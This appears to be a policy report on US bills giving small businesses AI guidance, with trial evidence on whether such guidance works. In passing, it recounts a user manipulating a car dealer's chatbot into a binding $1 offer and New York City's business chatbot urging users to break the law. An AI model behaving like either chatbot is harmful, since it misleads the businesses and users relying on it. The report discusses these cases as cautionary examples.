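NIST can afford one more employee. Its annual budget is well over $1 billion, and $200,000 a year is less than 0.02% of that. MacKenzie reports in *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, that the House has also passed a spending bill with a major increase for NIST. The same bill provides $30 million for a shared national facility that gives AI researchers computing power and data. H.R. 3679 might cost well under 1% of that amount in a year.

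Finding the right person to write the material could be harder than finding the money. That person would need to understand AI well enough to judge what vendors claim, and small firms well enough to know what an owner will read. People who know AI that well can earn much more at an AI company. NIST has had special authority to hire experts outside the normal federal process, but only until 2027, and the AI Advancement and Reliability Act would have extended it to 2029, according to the Congressional Budget Office. That bill went no further than H.R. 9197.

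NIST's AI specialists also have to revise the AI Risk Management Framework and finish the profiles on critical infrastructure and cybersecurity. Congress may soon give them more work. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 35 to 0 for the READ AI Models Act, which would have NIST run a pilot programme on documenting AI models, including standard templates for developers to fill in.

The documentation work could help small firms indirectly. NIST can't tell the accounting firm which receipt reader to buy, but if vendors described their models in a standard form, the owner could compare them on the same points. For this to work, developers would have to choose to fill in the templates, which would also be voluntary, and somebody would have to explain the results in plain language.

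Each new task is small, and the CBO sometimes assumes that NIST can absorb one without extra money, as it does with the encryption standards. That assumption becomes less safe as the tasks add up. When the same few specialists have to choose, they will probably put a framework revision ordered by the White House or a security problem affecting the power grid ahead of guides for small firms. The bill makes this more likely because it sets no deadline for the first guide.

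NIST could reduce the conflict by giving the job to its small-business staff and asking the AI specialists only to check the text. Its cybersecurity division already has a lead for small-business engagement, who works with small firms and the groups that represent them. That team has cut a long framework down to a few pages before and knows the partners who would distribute the result.

NIST could also start writing an AI guide for small firms now, without H.R. 3679. Nothing in the law prevents it, and NIST wrote its first security guide for small firms in 2009 without being told to.

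## How does the bill differ from other small-business AI bills?

H.R. 3679 would have NIST write or choose guidance on AI and distribute it through the SBA's partners. A month before the House passed H.R. 3679, it passed two bills that would give similar work to the SBA and its largest partner network. The AI for Main Street Act (H.R. 5764) would require Small Business Development Centers to advise firms on AI, and the AI-WISE Act (H.R. 5784) would require the SBA to put lessons online within 180 days. A Senate bill, S. 3888, would give NIST and its manufacturing centres much the same job as H.R. 3679, but with a deadline for the first material and stricter reporting requirements. None of the four bills specifies an amount of funding.

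### The AI for Main Street Act

The *AI for Main Street Act*, another U.S. House bill, would amend the Small Business Act so that Small Business Development Centers also help small firms evaluate AI for their operations. The centres would have to offer information, guidance and training on best practices, ways to bring AI into the business, and uses such as protecting data and complying with regulations. They would also have to reach out to firms "to the extent practical".

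The bill sets no deadline, requires no report to Congress and authorises no additional money. AI would be the 23rd item, (W), on the centres' list of services, and without extra money counsellors would have to take the time from other work. If each of the roughly 800 service locations helped two new firms a week with AI, they would reach about 80,000 firms a year, a little over 1% of small employers.

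The centres already do some of this work. Roger Williams, the Texas Republican who chairs the House Small Business Committee, said in the debate that they had launched a training programme called America's SBDC AI U with Google in September 2024. He presented the bill as building on that programme by making AI advice a core duty of the whole network (Congressional Record, 2026). That could matter where the local centre has shown little interest in AI, or if Google withdrew.

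Unlike H.R. 3679, the bill has no rule against favouring particular products. A counsellor could therefore tell an owner which tool to buy, but training developed with one large vendor could steer firms towards that vendor.

The House passed the bill by 395 votes to 14 on 20 January 2026. Eleven Republicans and three Democrats voted against it, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of January 20, 2026* (2026). None of them spoke in the debate, and the committee had approved the bill 27 to 0 in November, so no one argued against it at either stage. This is a guess, but some of the 14 may have disliked giving a federally supported network another duty, or doing so without funding.

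The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Small Business and Entrepreneurship on 26 January, and Congress Docket (2026) still listed this as the latest action in June. The bill has a Senate companion, which H.R. 3679 seems to lack. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell introduced the companion on 7 January, and the U.S. Senate's *AI for Mainstreet Act* (2026) describes the centres' new duty in the same words as the House bill. Cantwell also sits on the committee that now has both versions.

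### The AI-WISE Act

The Artificial Intelligence Wisdom for Innovative Small Enterprises Act would require the SBA, rather than NIST, to create "educational resources and modules" about AI tools and publish them on a learning website the agency already runs. The lessons would be due within 180 days of the bill becoming law.

The text, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), lists ten topics that the lessons must cover as far as practicable. They include:

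- how AI models work, and how their limits affect what they produce;
- how to tell whether a piece of software uses AI;
- how to keep the information that users type in private;
- how to keep people involved in important decisions;
- how to judge whether a tool meets a need and is worth adopting.

The SBA's brief is more useful and more sceptical than the one H.R. 3679 gives NIST. NIST would have to promote the adoption of suitable uses of AI, whereas an SBA lesson could succeed by persuading an owner not to buy a chatbot.

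The SBA would have to consult NIST and a new working group on keeping the lessons accurate. The group would include at least one AI expert each from a company, a university and an organisation that works on making AI reliable and secure, plus someone from each resource partner. The bill exempts the group from the federal law on advisory committees, which generally requires open meetings. This should make the group quicker to set up but would make it harder to see whose advice the SBA took. OpenAI and Intuit, which sell software to small firms, sent letters supporting the bill, according to the House Committee on Small Business (2026). Companies like them would be natural candidates for the private-sector seat. However, the bill forbids the lessons from favouring any model, tool or developer.

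Like the AI for Main Street Act, the AI-WISE Act authorises no additional money. The House passed it on the same day, by voice vote. Congress Docket's *AI–WISE Act* (2026) shows the same referral on 26 January and nothing later as of June. Both bills joined other small-business bills awaiting Senate action. Williams had said in November that 18 such bills passed by the House in 2025 were waiting for the Senate.

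### The Senate's training bill

Cantwell and Jerry Moran introduced the first version, S. 4487, in June 2024. That bill, the U.S. Senate's *Small Business Artificial Intelligence Training and Toolkit Act of 2024* (2024), would have had the Commerce Department produce training material and toolkits for small firms within a year. The Commerce Committee approved it with amendments that dropped the toolkits, replaced reviews every two years with annual ones and ended the programme after three years, but it never became law.

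The two senators introduced its successor, S. 3888, on 12 February 2026, eleven days before the House passed H.R. 3679. The U.S. Senate's *Small Business Artificial Intelligence Training Act of 2026* (2026) closely follows the amended 2024 text. The Commerce Department would work through NIST and the Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, the network of manufacturing advisers that H.R. 3679 leaves out. The training would have to cover how to write instructions for AI tools and use AI in tasks such as accounting, marketing, getting credit and exporting.

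S. 3888 would require much better evidence than H.R. 3679 would. Annual reports would have to state how many firms use the material, what types of firms they are, and how it affects their revenues, sales and workforces. Those effects would be difficult to measure because a firm's sales change for many reasons besides a training course, and the bill doesn't specify a method. But having to report on sales would give the department a reason to start collecting data early.

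The programme is limited to three years, so if the department took the full year to produce the material, it would have only two years to distribute it and measure results. The second annual report would be due on the day the programme ended.

The bill also allows grants to organisations that train small firms, but does not require them or set an amount. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the 2024 version would cost $2 million, which is too little to fund a large grant programme. The Senate Commerce Committee says the 2026 bill lets the department use private donations for the grants and reserves at least 25% of them for rural or underserved areas. The text the committee posted contains neither provision, so training organisations can't count on either.

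S. 3888 went to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. Congress Docket's *Small Business Artificial Intelligence Training Act of 2026* (2026) listed no further action as of June.

### The four bills side by side

| | H.R. 3679 | AI for Main Street Act (H.R. 5764) | AI-WISE Act (H.R. 5784) | Senate training bill (S. 3888) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | NIST | Small Business Development Centers | SBA, consulting NIST and a working group | Commerce Department, through NIST and its manufacturing centres |
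| Product | Guides, case studies and other resources | Advice, training and outreach | Online lessons | Training material, and possibly grants to trainers |
| Delivery | SBA resource partners | The centres themselves | An existing SBA website, which partners publicise | SBA resource partners and a network that helps firms win government contracts |
| First deadline | Review within two years | None | Lessons within 180 days | Material within one year |
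| Reports to Congress | One, within four years | None | None | One after a year, then annually from the second year |
| Money | Subject to appropriations | No additional amounts | No additional amounts | No sum named |
| House vote | Passed by voice vote, 23 February 2026 | Passed 395–14, 20 January 2026 | Passed by voice vote, 20 January 2026 | None |
| Senate committee | Commerce, since 24 February | Small Business, since 26 January | Small Business, since 26 January | Commerce, since 12 February |

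### A bicycle shop that wants a chatbot

Suppose Congress enacted all four bills on 15 December 2026. A bicycle shop with six staff wants a chatbot on its website to answer questions about opening hours, repairs and returns.

The shop has good reason to be careful. Nydia Velázquez, the House Small Business Committee's senior Democrat, told the committee about a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California. She said a user manipulated the dealer's customer-service chatbot into offering a Tahoe for a dollar, and the chatbot added that the deal was legally binding. A bicycle shop has less to lose, but a customer could just as easily talk its chatbot into promising a refund.

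The owner might get help in this order:

1. In January 2027, the nearest Small Business Development Center can already offer advice, since its new duty has no start date. But none of the new federal material exists yet, so the quality of the advice depends on what the counsellor happens to know.
2. By June 2027, the SBA's lessons are online. They explain why a chatbot can state a returns policy that the shop doesn't have, and what to look for in a vendor's terms. The owner decides that the chatbot may answer questions but must pass refunds and discounts to a person.
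3. By December 2027, the training under S. 3888 shows the owner how to write the chatbot's instructions. The shop gives it the real returns policy and tells it to refer anything else to staff.
4. By December 2028, perhaps, NIST's resources under H.R. 3679 include a case study of a shop that tested its chatbot before launch. That shop ran 100 old customer emails through it, then had an employee spend an hour trying to trick it into giving discounts.

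At its best, this system would give owners lessons at any hour, case studies that show what went wrong elsewhere, and a counsellor who can look at two actual products with them and say which suits the shop. No online guide can replace the counsellor's advice, and the AI for Main Street Act is the only one of the four bills that requires such advice.

Testing advice would be most useful before the shop's chatbot goes live, but it could arrive last because H.R. 3679 has no deadline for its first resources. By December 2028, the shop might have been using the chatbot for more than a year.

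The bills also overlap, since three of them would have a federal agency produce introductory material on using AI. Two of those would have NIST help write it for the same readers and distribute it through the same partners. Counsellors would then have to choose which of three official introductions to recommend, and business owners might give up before finishing one.

The agencies could avoid most of this without a change in the law. H.R. 3679 lets NIST "identify" existing resources, so NIST could use the SBA's lessons as its basic introduction and concentrate on testing, security and case studies, where it has more to add. The two agencies could agree on this when the SBA consults NIST, as the AI-WISE Act would require. Congress could do better by merging H.R. 3679 with S. 3888, keeping the Senate bill's one-year deadline and reporting, and the House bill's case studies and lack of an end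 date.

None of the four bills would pay for the chatbot. A separate House bill, the Small Business Technological Act (H.R. 915), would confirm that firms can use loans from the SBA's main lending programme, 7(a), to buy business software, including AI tools. The House debated it in June but put off the vote, according to FedScoop's *House passes bill to force SBA's hand on AI reporting*. The bill could help a firm buying an expensive system, but a shop paying a small monthly subscription has little use for a loan.

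### Can the SBA carry out its part?

The SBA Artificial Intelligence Utilization Act (H.R. 8881), which the House passed by voice vote on 23 June 2026, covers the SBA's own use of AI and would give nothing directly to small firms. The SBA would have to report to Congress within 90 days, and then every year, on how it uses AI, what the risks are and how people stay involved in important decisions.

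The background to H.R. 8881 raises some doubt about the AI-WISE Act, which would have the SBA write lessons on AI. FedScoop reports that the SBA failed for years to comply with federal rules on reporting its uses of AI. It published its first list in March 2026, two months late. The SBA might still write good lessons, but it is not an obvious choice to teach others about AI when it has been slow to examine its own tools.

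The SBA has also left at least one similar order from Congress unfulfilled. LaMonica McIver, a New Jersey Democrat, told the House Committee on Small Business that the agency had yet to implement a programme promoting employee ownership that Congress had required six years earlier. The AI-WISE Act's 180-day deadline is better than none, but the SBA might not meet it, particularly with fewer staff and no new money.

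With too few counsellors, the SBA might also turn to a chatbot to advise owners. New York City launched one for small businesses in 2023. Arguing for H.R. 8881, Johnny Olszewski, a Maryland Democrat, told the House that a news investigation had found the chatbot consistently urging users to break the law, and that the mayor later shut it down, calling it "unusable" (Congressional Record, 2026). The case is also a warning for the other bills, because advice from a government website carries more authority than advice from a commercial chatbot, which an owner may check.

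The House also passed the Small Business Cybersecurity Assistance Evaluation Act (H.R. 8880) that day. It would have the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, study the cybersecurity help that federal programmes give small firms. If the study measured results as well as listing programmes, it could provide some of the missing evidence about whether firms benefit from NIST's Small Business Cybersecurity Corner, the model for H.R. 3679.

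### Why guidance passes so easily

The House Small Business Committee approved both of its AI bills by 27 votes to 0 on 18 November 2025. It approved four other bills that day by the same vote, and a seventh, on the burden of regulation, by 18 to 9.

That bill, H.R. 4305, would make permanent a hotline through which small businesses can report burdensome federal rules. Its sponsor, Wisconsin Republican Tony Wied, said that regulations issued under President Biden had imposed nearly $1.8 trillion in new costs and required 360 million hours of compliance work. Republicans wanted the hotline to focus on regulations so that complaints about them would not be overlooked amid arguments over trade policy.

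Democrats replied that tariffs, inflation and health costs were hurting small firms more than regulation. Velázquez objected that the bill counted the costs of rules but not their benefits. Hillary Scholten of Michigan, who sponsored the AI-WISE Act and co-led the AI for Main Street Act, warned that large companies could pose as small ones and file anonymous complaints. Two Democratic amendments to widen the hotline each failed, 12 to 15.

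Although the argument was not about AI, it helps explain why Congress has produced so many similar AI bills. Both parties can support free, voluntary guidance without giving up their positions on regulation. Other measures might help the bicycle shop more, such as requiring chatbot vendors to disclose what they do with customers' messages, or exempting small firms from some state AI rules. But the disclosure requirement would add a regulation and the exemption would remove protections, so either would probably divide the committee much as the hotline did.

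## Does free guidance or training change what small firms do?

In some recent trials, free training increased small firms' use of AI, and sometimes their sales or profits. The evidence for written guides is much weaker, mainly because few owners read them. H.R. 3679 relies on written material, although the SBA's counsellors could build training around it.

For the bill to help a firm, the owner has to hear of NIST's material, read it, change something at the firm and gain from the change. Firms drop out at every step. If one in ten of the remaining firms got past each step, one in 10,000 would benefit.

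The best evidence on free guidance and training comes from randomised trials, in which researchers use a lottery to decide which firms get help. The winners and losers should be alike at the start, so a later difference between them probably comes from the help.

### Do owners hear about it and read it?

The UK government's Business Basics Programme tested ways of getting small and medium-sized firms to adopt existing technology and better management. It funded 32 projects between 2018 and 2022, including 17 randomised trials. *Unpicking the Productivity Puzzle* (Phipps and Fuller, 2024) reports that the projects aimed to recruit more than 9,400 firms but reached only 37% of that target. Two of the 17 trials recruited as many firms as planned. The pandemic made recruitment harder, but Phipps and Fuller think it mostly worsened existing problems.

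One of the projects, Be the Business Digital, closely resembled what NIST would do. It offered a free website with case studies of other small firms and practical advice on choosing digital systems. The project encouraged firms to visit the site, but too few did for anyone to test whether it worked. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Be the Business Digital* (2022) describes the recruitment problems and the revised evaluation that followed.

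That project also relied on intermediaries, as the bill does. It asked bank relationship managers to raise technology with their small-business clients, and another project asked accountants to do the same. Many of the managers and accountants had no time for it or felt it wasn't their job. The SBA's counsellors are better placed, since advising firms is their job and owners come to them for advice, but they may be just as short of time.

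Owners who do hear of a guide often don't use it. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Half got an AI adviser, and the other half got a written business guide with regular reminders to use it. When the researchers later asked all the owners what they had changed in their businesses, only one mentioned the guide. The researchers had chosen the guide as a placebo because earlier studies had found that giving owners such texts almost never has an effect.

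This counts against a bill built around written resources, but the Kenyan owners hadn't asked for a guide, and it covered business in general. An accountant who searches for advice on putting tax records into a chatbot is more likely to read a page that answers that specific question.

Online courses do somewhat better, though results vary a lot. In two Business Basics projects, one of them on cybersecurity, many of the firms that signed up never started. Adding reminders, videos, games and a story to the cybersecurity course did not clearly help. But about 90% of those who signed up for a course on coaching skills started it, and more than half reached the midpoint. Its provider charged a fee in advance, which may have put off people who weren't serious. NIST's resources will presumably be free, so a short guide would probably work better than a course with many modules.

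### What have trials of AI help found?

Three trials, including the Kenyan one, tested different kinds of help with AI. *Mapping AI into Production*, a March 2026 working paper by Kim, Kim and Koning, reports an experiment with start-ups. Pereira-Lopez (2025) registered a trial of AI workshops for small and medium-sized firms in the Czech Republic, in *Creating Ecosystems for Innovation in SMEs*. Marsheck's *AI for social good* gives an early result from what appears to be the same trial.

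| | Kenya | Start-ups in several countries | Czech Republic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 640 small businesses | 515 high-growth start-ups | 168 small and medium-sized firms |
| Help | An AI adviser on WhatsApp, using OpenAI's GPT-4 | Case studies and workshops on how other firms had reorganised their work around AI | Workshops with practice in tools such as ChatGPT and Canva Pro |
| Comparison group | A written business guide | The same AI tools and technical training, plus workshops on general entrepreneurship | No programme |
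| Effect on AI use | 275 of the 322 owners offered the adviser used it | 44% more uses of AI found | Not yet reported |
| Effect on sales or profit | None on average; about 8% worse for weaker businesses and 15% better for stronger ones | Revenue 1.9 times as high | Profits grew compared with similar firms; size of the gain not reported |

#### Case studies for start-ups

The start-up trial is the best evidence for the case studies that H.R. 3679 requires. In *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard reports that all the firms had access to advanced AI models, credits to pay for them and technical training. Only the treated firms learned how other companies had reorganised around AI. They found more uses for it, completed 12% more tasks and were 18% more likely to win paying customers than the other firms.

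The researchers call the obstacle "the mapping problem", meaning the difficulty of finding where AI creates value within a firm. Many small firms that answer "not applicable" in the Census survey may have the same problem.

The revenue result needs more caution because the trial's registration, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025), listed the number of AI uses as a primary outcome and revenue as a secondary one. The revenue gains were also largest among the top 10% of firms, so a typical firm gained much less than the average. Doubling revenue is also easier for a start-up with very little of it, which may need only one new customer, than for a restaurant that has traded for 20 years.

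Besides reading examples, the treated firms attended interactive workshops where they were pressed to apply AI across the business, as part of a programme lasting several weeks. A case study on NIST's website would give an owner the examples but not the workshops, so it would probably have a much smaller effect.

#### An AI adviser in Kenya

Otis and colleagues found no clear average effect in the Kenyan trial, but businesses with weaker sales and profits beforehand did worse, while stronger ones appeared to do better. The loss is statistically more certain than the gain. The later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, puts the loss at nearly 10% and says that stronger businesses "may have" gained over 15%.

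The two groups asked similar questions and got similar answers, with an average of nearly two dozen suggestions per owner, but they followed different suggestions. Weaker owners more often cut prices or bought advertising, which may not bring in enough customers to cover the cost. Stronger owners found changes that suited their business, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash.

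This is an early result from owners with limited experience. The median owner was 26 and had run the business for a year. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and newer models may give better advice. The later trials look more encouraging on average, with higher revenue among the start-ups and higher profits among the Czech firms. But they tested training for owners, not an AI adviser, so they don't show that the Kenyan result was wrong. The largest gains in the start-up trial were also among the top firms.

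Studies of employees often find the opposite pattern. Marsheck describes research in which AI helped less skilled consultants and customer-service agents most. They had fairly well-defined tasks, whereas the Kenyan owners had to decide what to work on and which advice to trust. NIST's guides should therefore be safer if they recommend specific tasks, such as reading receipts, with a way to check the output than if they tell owners to ask a chatbot how to grow.

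#### Trials still to report

*AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs* (Balmaceda and Ronconi, 2025), a registered trial in Chile, tests something close to the bill's method. Its short, free online course introduces generative AI and uses it in tasks such as marketing and record-keeping. The trial was due to end in October 2026. Researchers are also testing AI advisers with 600 informal firms in Indonesia (*The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia*) and a voice chatbot with 1,200 business owners in Tanzania, according to Innovations for Poverty Action.

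*AI Adoption* (Aristidou, 2025) describes a British trial designed to compare advice with more expensive support. The plan was to give 300 to 400 small and medium-sized firms a half-day workshop. Some would then receive AI tools free for a year, and others would receive the tools and nine months of consulting. The trial should show what tools and consulting add to a workshop, but not whether the workshop itself helps, because every firm attends one.

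### Does using AI make a firm more money?

A firm can follow good advice and still see its profits fall at first. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied American manufacturers using Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021. Firms that adopted AI in production became less productive and less profitable in the short run, and gained only later. Older businesses lost the most. Installing AI on a production line is much more disruptive than using a chatbot to write letters, so an accounting firm should expect a smaller dip. But a machine shop that follows NIST's advice might look worse off if NIST measures its profits after six months.

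Size and training may matter too. Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real* summarises research in which medium and large companies got most of the productivity gains from AI. Each extra percentage point of spending on staff training increased AI's effect on productivity by 5.9%. The training result supports helping firms use AI well, but a free guide is much less useful than time spent training staff.

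### Why client surveys make programmes look better than they are

Help to Grow: Management, a British programme, gives leaders of small and medium-sized firms 12 weeks of training and mentoring for £750. Almost all who completed it would recommend it, and 90% said they had shared what they learned with others at their firm. The Department for Business and Trade's *Evaluation of Help to Grow* (2026) also looked at administrative records and found better business survival, but no statistically significant improvement in growth or productivity.

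The records ended in March 2023, less than two years after the programme began. According to the evaluation, effects on growth and productivity usually take at least five years to appear, so the programme may still prove effective. Participants were highly satisfied, but that does not show that the programme had made their firms more productive.

Surveys also suffer from self-selection, because firms that choose to take part differ from those that don't. Suppose a town has 1,000 small firms. Sales grow by 10% a year at the 200 run by ambitious owners and by 2% at the other 800. A local centre offers a useless AI workshop, and 70 ambitious owners and 30 others attend.

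Over the next year, sales grow by an average of 7.6% at the firms that attended and 3.2% at those that didn't. The workshop seems to have more than doubled growth, although it had no effect. If the centre surveys only the firms that attended, they can truthfully report that their sales rose.

A lottery solves the problem. If the centre admits 50 of the 100 applicants at random, each half should contain about 35 ambitious owners. Sales in both halves would then grow by about 7.6%, and the centre would learn that its workshop had not increased sales.

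Self-selection weakens many evaluations of the networks that might distribute NIST's work. The Small Business Development Centers and the Manufacturing Extension Partnership have long relied heavily on surveys that ask clients what they gained. These surveys can help show which services clients value, but they are weak evidence of extra sales because the clients chose to come and can only guess how they would have done without help. Self-selection may also affect the survival result for Help to Grow: Management, since an owner willing to pay £750 and commit 12 weeks may be better at keeping a firm alive.

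Selection bias can also affect research on AI training. In *AI Business Applications Training and Business Outcomes*, Drydakis (2025) studies the association between university-led training and results at small British firms. An association could arise because the training worked or because firms already improving were more likely to sign up.

### Would personal advice or a subsidy work better?

Personal advice has a better record than written guidance. Phipps and Fuller describe studies in which Indian textile factories still had better management and productivity eight to nine years after consultants helped them, and Mexican firms still benefited from a year of consulting five years later. These programmes gave firms far more help than a short meeting with a counsellor would. In one British project, mentors had only four hours with each firm, and many organisers felt this help had barely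 begun to address the firms' needs.

The drawback of advising firms directly is the cost. At an assumed $100 an hour, the $1 million that H.R. 3679 might cost over five years would buy 12 hours of advice for about 830 firms. A written guide could reach far more firms for the same money, but it could help only those that read it.

Group workshops are a compromise. *Evaluation of the Evolve Digital programme to promote digital adoption* (Jibril, Mensmann and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial in which all the small family firms could use the same training material online, but only some joined workshops with a facilitator and other owners. The workshops raised firms' intention to adopt digital technology by about half a point on a four-point scale. Firms that intend to adopt technology may not buy it, but the comparison suggests that the SBA's partners could get more out of NIST's guides by running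 workshops on them than by emailing them to clients.

Subsidies can help where money is the obstacle. Help to Grow: Digital, another British scheme, combined a free advice website with a discount on new software. The discount covered up to half the price, capped at £5,000 (*Help to Grow*, 2024). A similar discount would do little for a café that could already use a free chatbot. Subsidizing expertise may be more useful than subsidizing software. Phipps and Fuller cite a Nigerian study in which subsidies to hire specialists or outsource work changed business practices as much as training or consulting did, at half the cost.

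Removing one obstacle may also just expose another. The ADAPT project in Cheshire seems to have taught firms about digital accounting and payment tools, but the firms then worried about the cost or about lacking the skills to use them. In the Census survey, few firms with no plans to use AI cite cost as a reason, but more could do so once a guide has convinced them that AI is useful.

Written information can still work if it is about the reader's own firm. Researchers at the University of Nottingham sent businesses a comparison of their websites with their competitors', and the businesses improved their sites in response. NIST can't write a separate report for each of millions of firms, but it could offer a ten-question test. An accountant whose answers showed that staff use free chatbots and that the firm has no rule about client data would see the advice on that problem first.

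### Could a small effect still justify the cost?

The best argument for the guides is that they could be worth their cost even if very few firms benefit. Suppose 1% of the country's 6.3 million small employers find NIST's material and a quarter of those read it. If one reader in ten makes a useful change that they wouldn't otherwise have made, about 1,575 firms benefit. A $1 million programme would break even if each gained about $635, roughly the value of saving an hour of a bookkeeper's time every month for two years.

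Owners' time is also a cost. If each of the 15,750 readers spends an hour on the guide and values that hour at $50, the total cost rises to almost $1.8 million, and each firm that benefits would have to gain about $1,135 to cover it. A 15-page guide is therefore considerably better value than a 100-page one, unless the extra pages help many more firms.

Bad advice could also make some firms worse off, as may have happened in Kenya. NIST can reduce that risk by telling owners how to test a tool cheaply and when to give up on it. An owner who avoids a useless subscription because of the guidance also benefits, although counting AI users would not measure this benefit.

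The calculation depends most on the assumption that one reader in ten benefits, and no trial supports that figure for a guide like NIST's. If only one in a hundred benefits, each of those firms would have to gain more than $11,000, which seems unlikely for most of them.

### Is a review every two years enough?

AI changes fast enough that a guide could become misleading between reviews. The accounting firm's receipt reader made mistakes on handwritten receipts, so a guide might sensibly advise firms to enter those by hand. If NIST left that advice unchanged for two years, firms could still be typing in receipts long after newer tools had solved the problem. An outdated guide could also omit a new danger, such as an AI agent that can send clients' documents without approval.

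The bill's minimum is one review every two years. NIST could update its advice as often as every month, but nothing requires it to, and its latest security guide for small firms spent more than two years in drafts. Annual reviews, which a Senate committee chose for the training bill in 2024, would be a safer minimum.

NIST could also keep advice that will soon go out of date separate from its main guide. The guide would explain how to test a tool and what to ask its vendor. A short web page, marked with its date, would cover what current tools do well and badly, and a NIST employee could check it every three months. This would cost little, and NIST wouldn't have to revise the whole collection each time.

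### What would the report to Congress need to measure?

The feedback that the bill requires in the four-year report would help NIST improve the guides, but it couldn't show that they had changed what firms do. For that, NIST would need to know:

- how many different small firms opened the material, by size and industry, because one consultant might download the same guide ten times;
- whether those firms used AI for a new task, stopped a risky practice or dropped a poor tool within a year;
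- what happened to their costs, sales and survival, from official records where possible;
- how similar firms did over the same period without being pointed to the material;
- how much money NIST and its partners spent, and how much time owners did.

In the British trial, Aristidou plans to count the AI tools each firm uses, the share of employees using them and the business functions involved. The researchers will also combine firms' own answers on revenue and employment with data from Companies House, the UK's company register. American researchers could do something similar with tax or Census records, with rules to protect firms' privacy.

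NIST could test its guide by randomising who hears about it first, since it couldn't fairly keep a public guide from half the country. Suppose the SBA's partners have 20,000 clients on their mailing lists. They email the guide to 10,000 clients chosen at random, and to the rest a year later. Just before the second email, they ask both groups whether they have started using AI for a new task. If 27% of the first group and 25% of the second say yes, the email led about 200 more firms to start.

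Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that size if nearly every firm answered, but it easily could if only one in ten replied, as in last winter's Census survey. Sales vary even more from firm to firm, so NIST would need a larger sample or a larger effect to detect a change in sales. Official records would help because they cover firms that ignore surveys.

NIST would have to plan the lottery before publishing anything, because the partners couldn't compare the two groups properly once they had sent the guide to everyone. If the bill became law in December 2026 and the first guide came out in late 2028, a one-year comparison would end in late 2029, about a year before the report was due.
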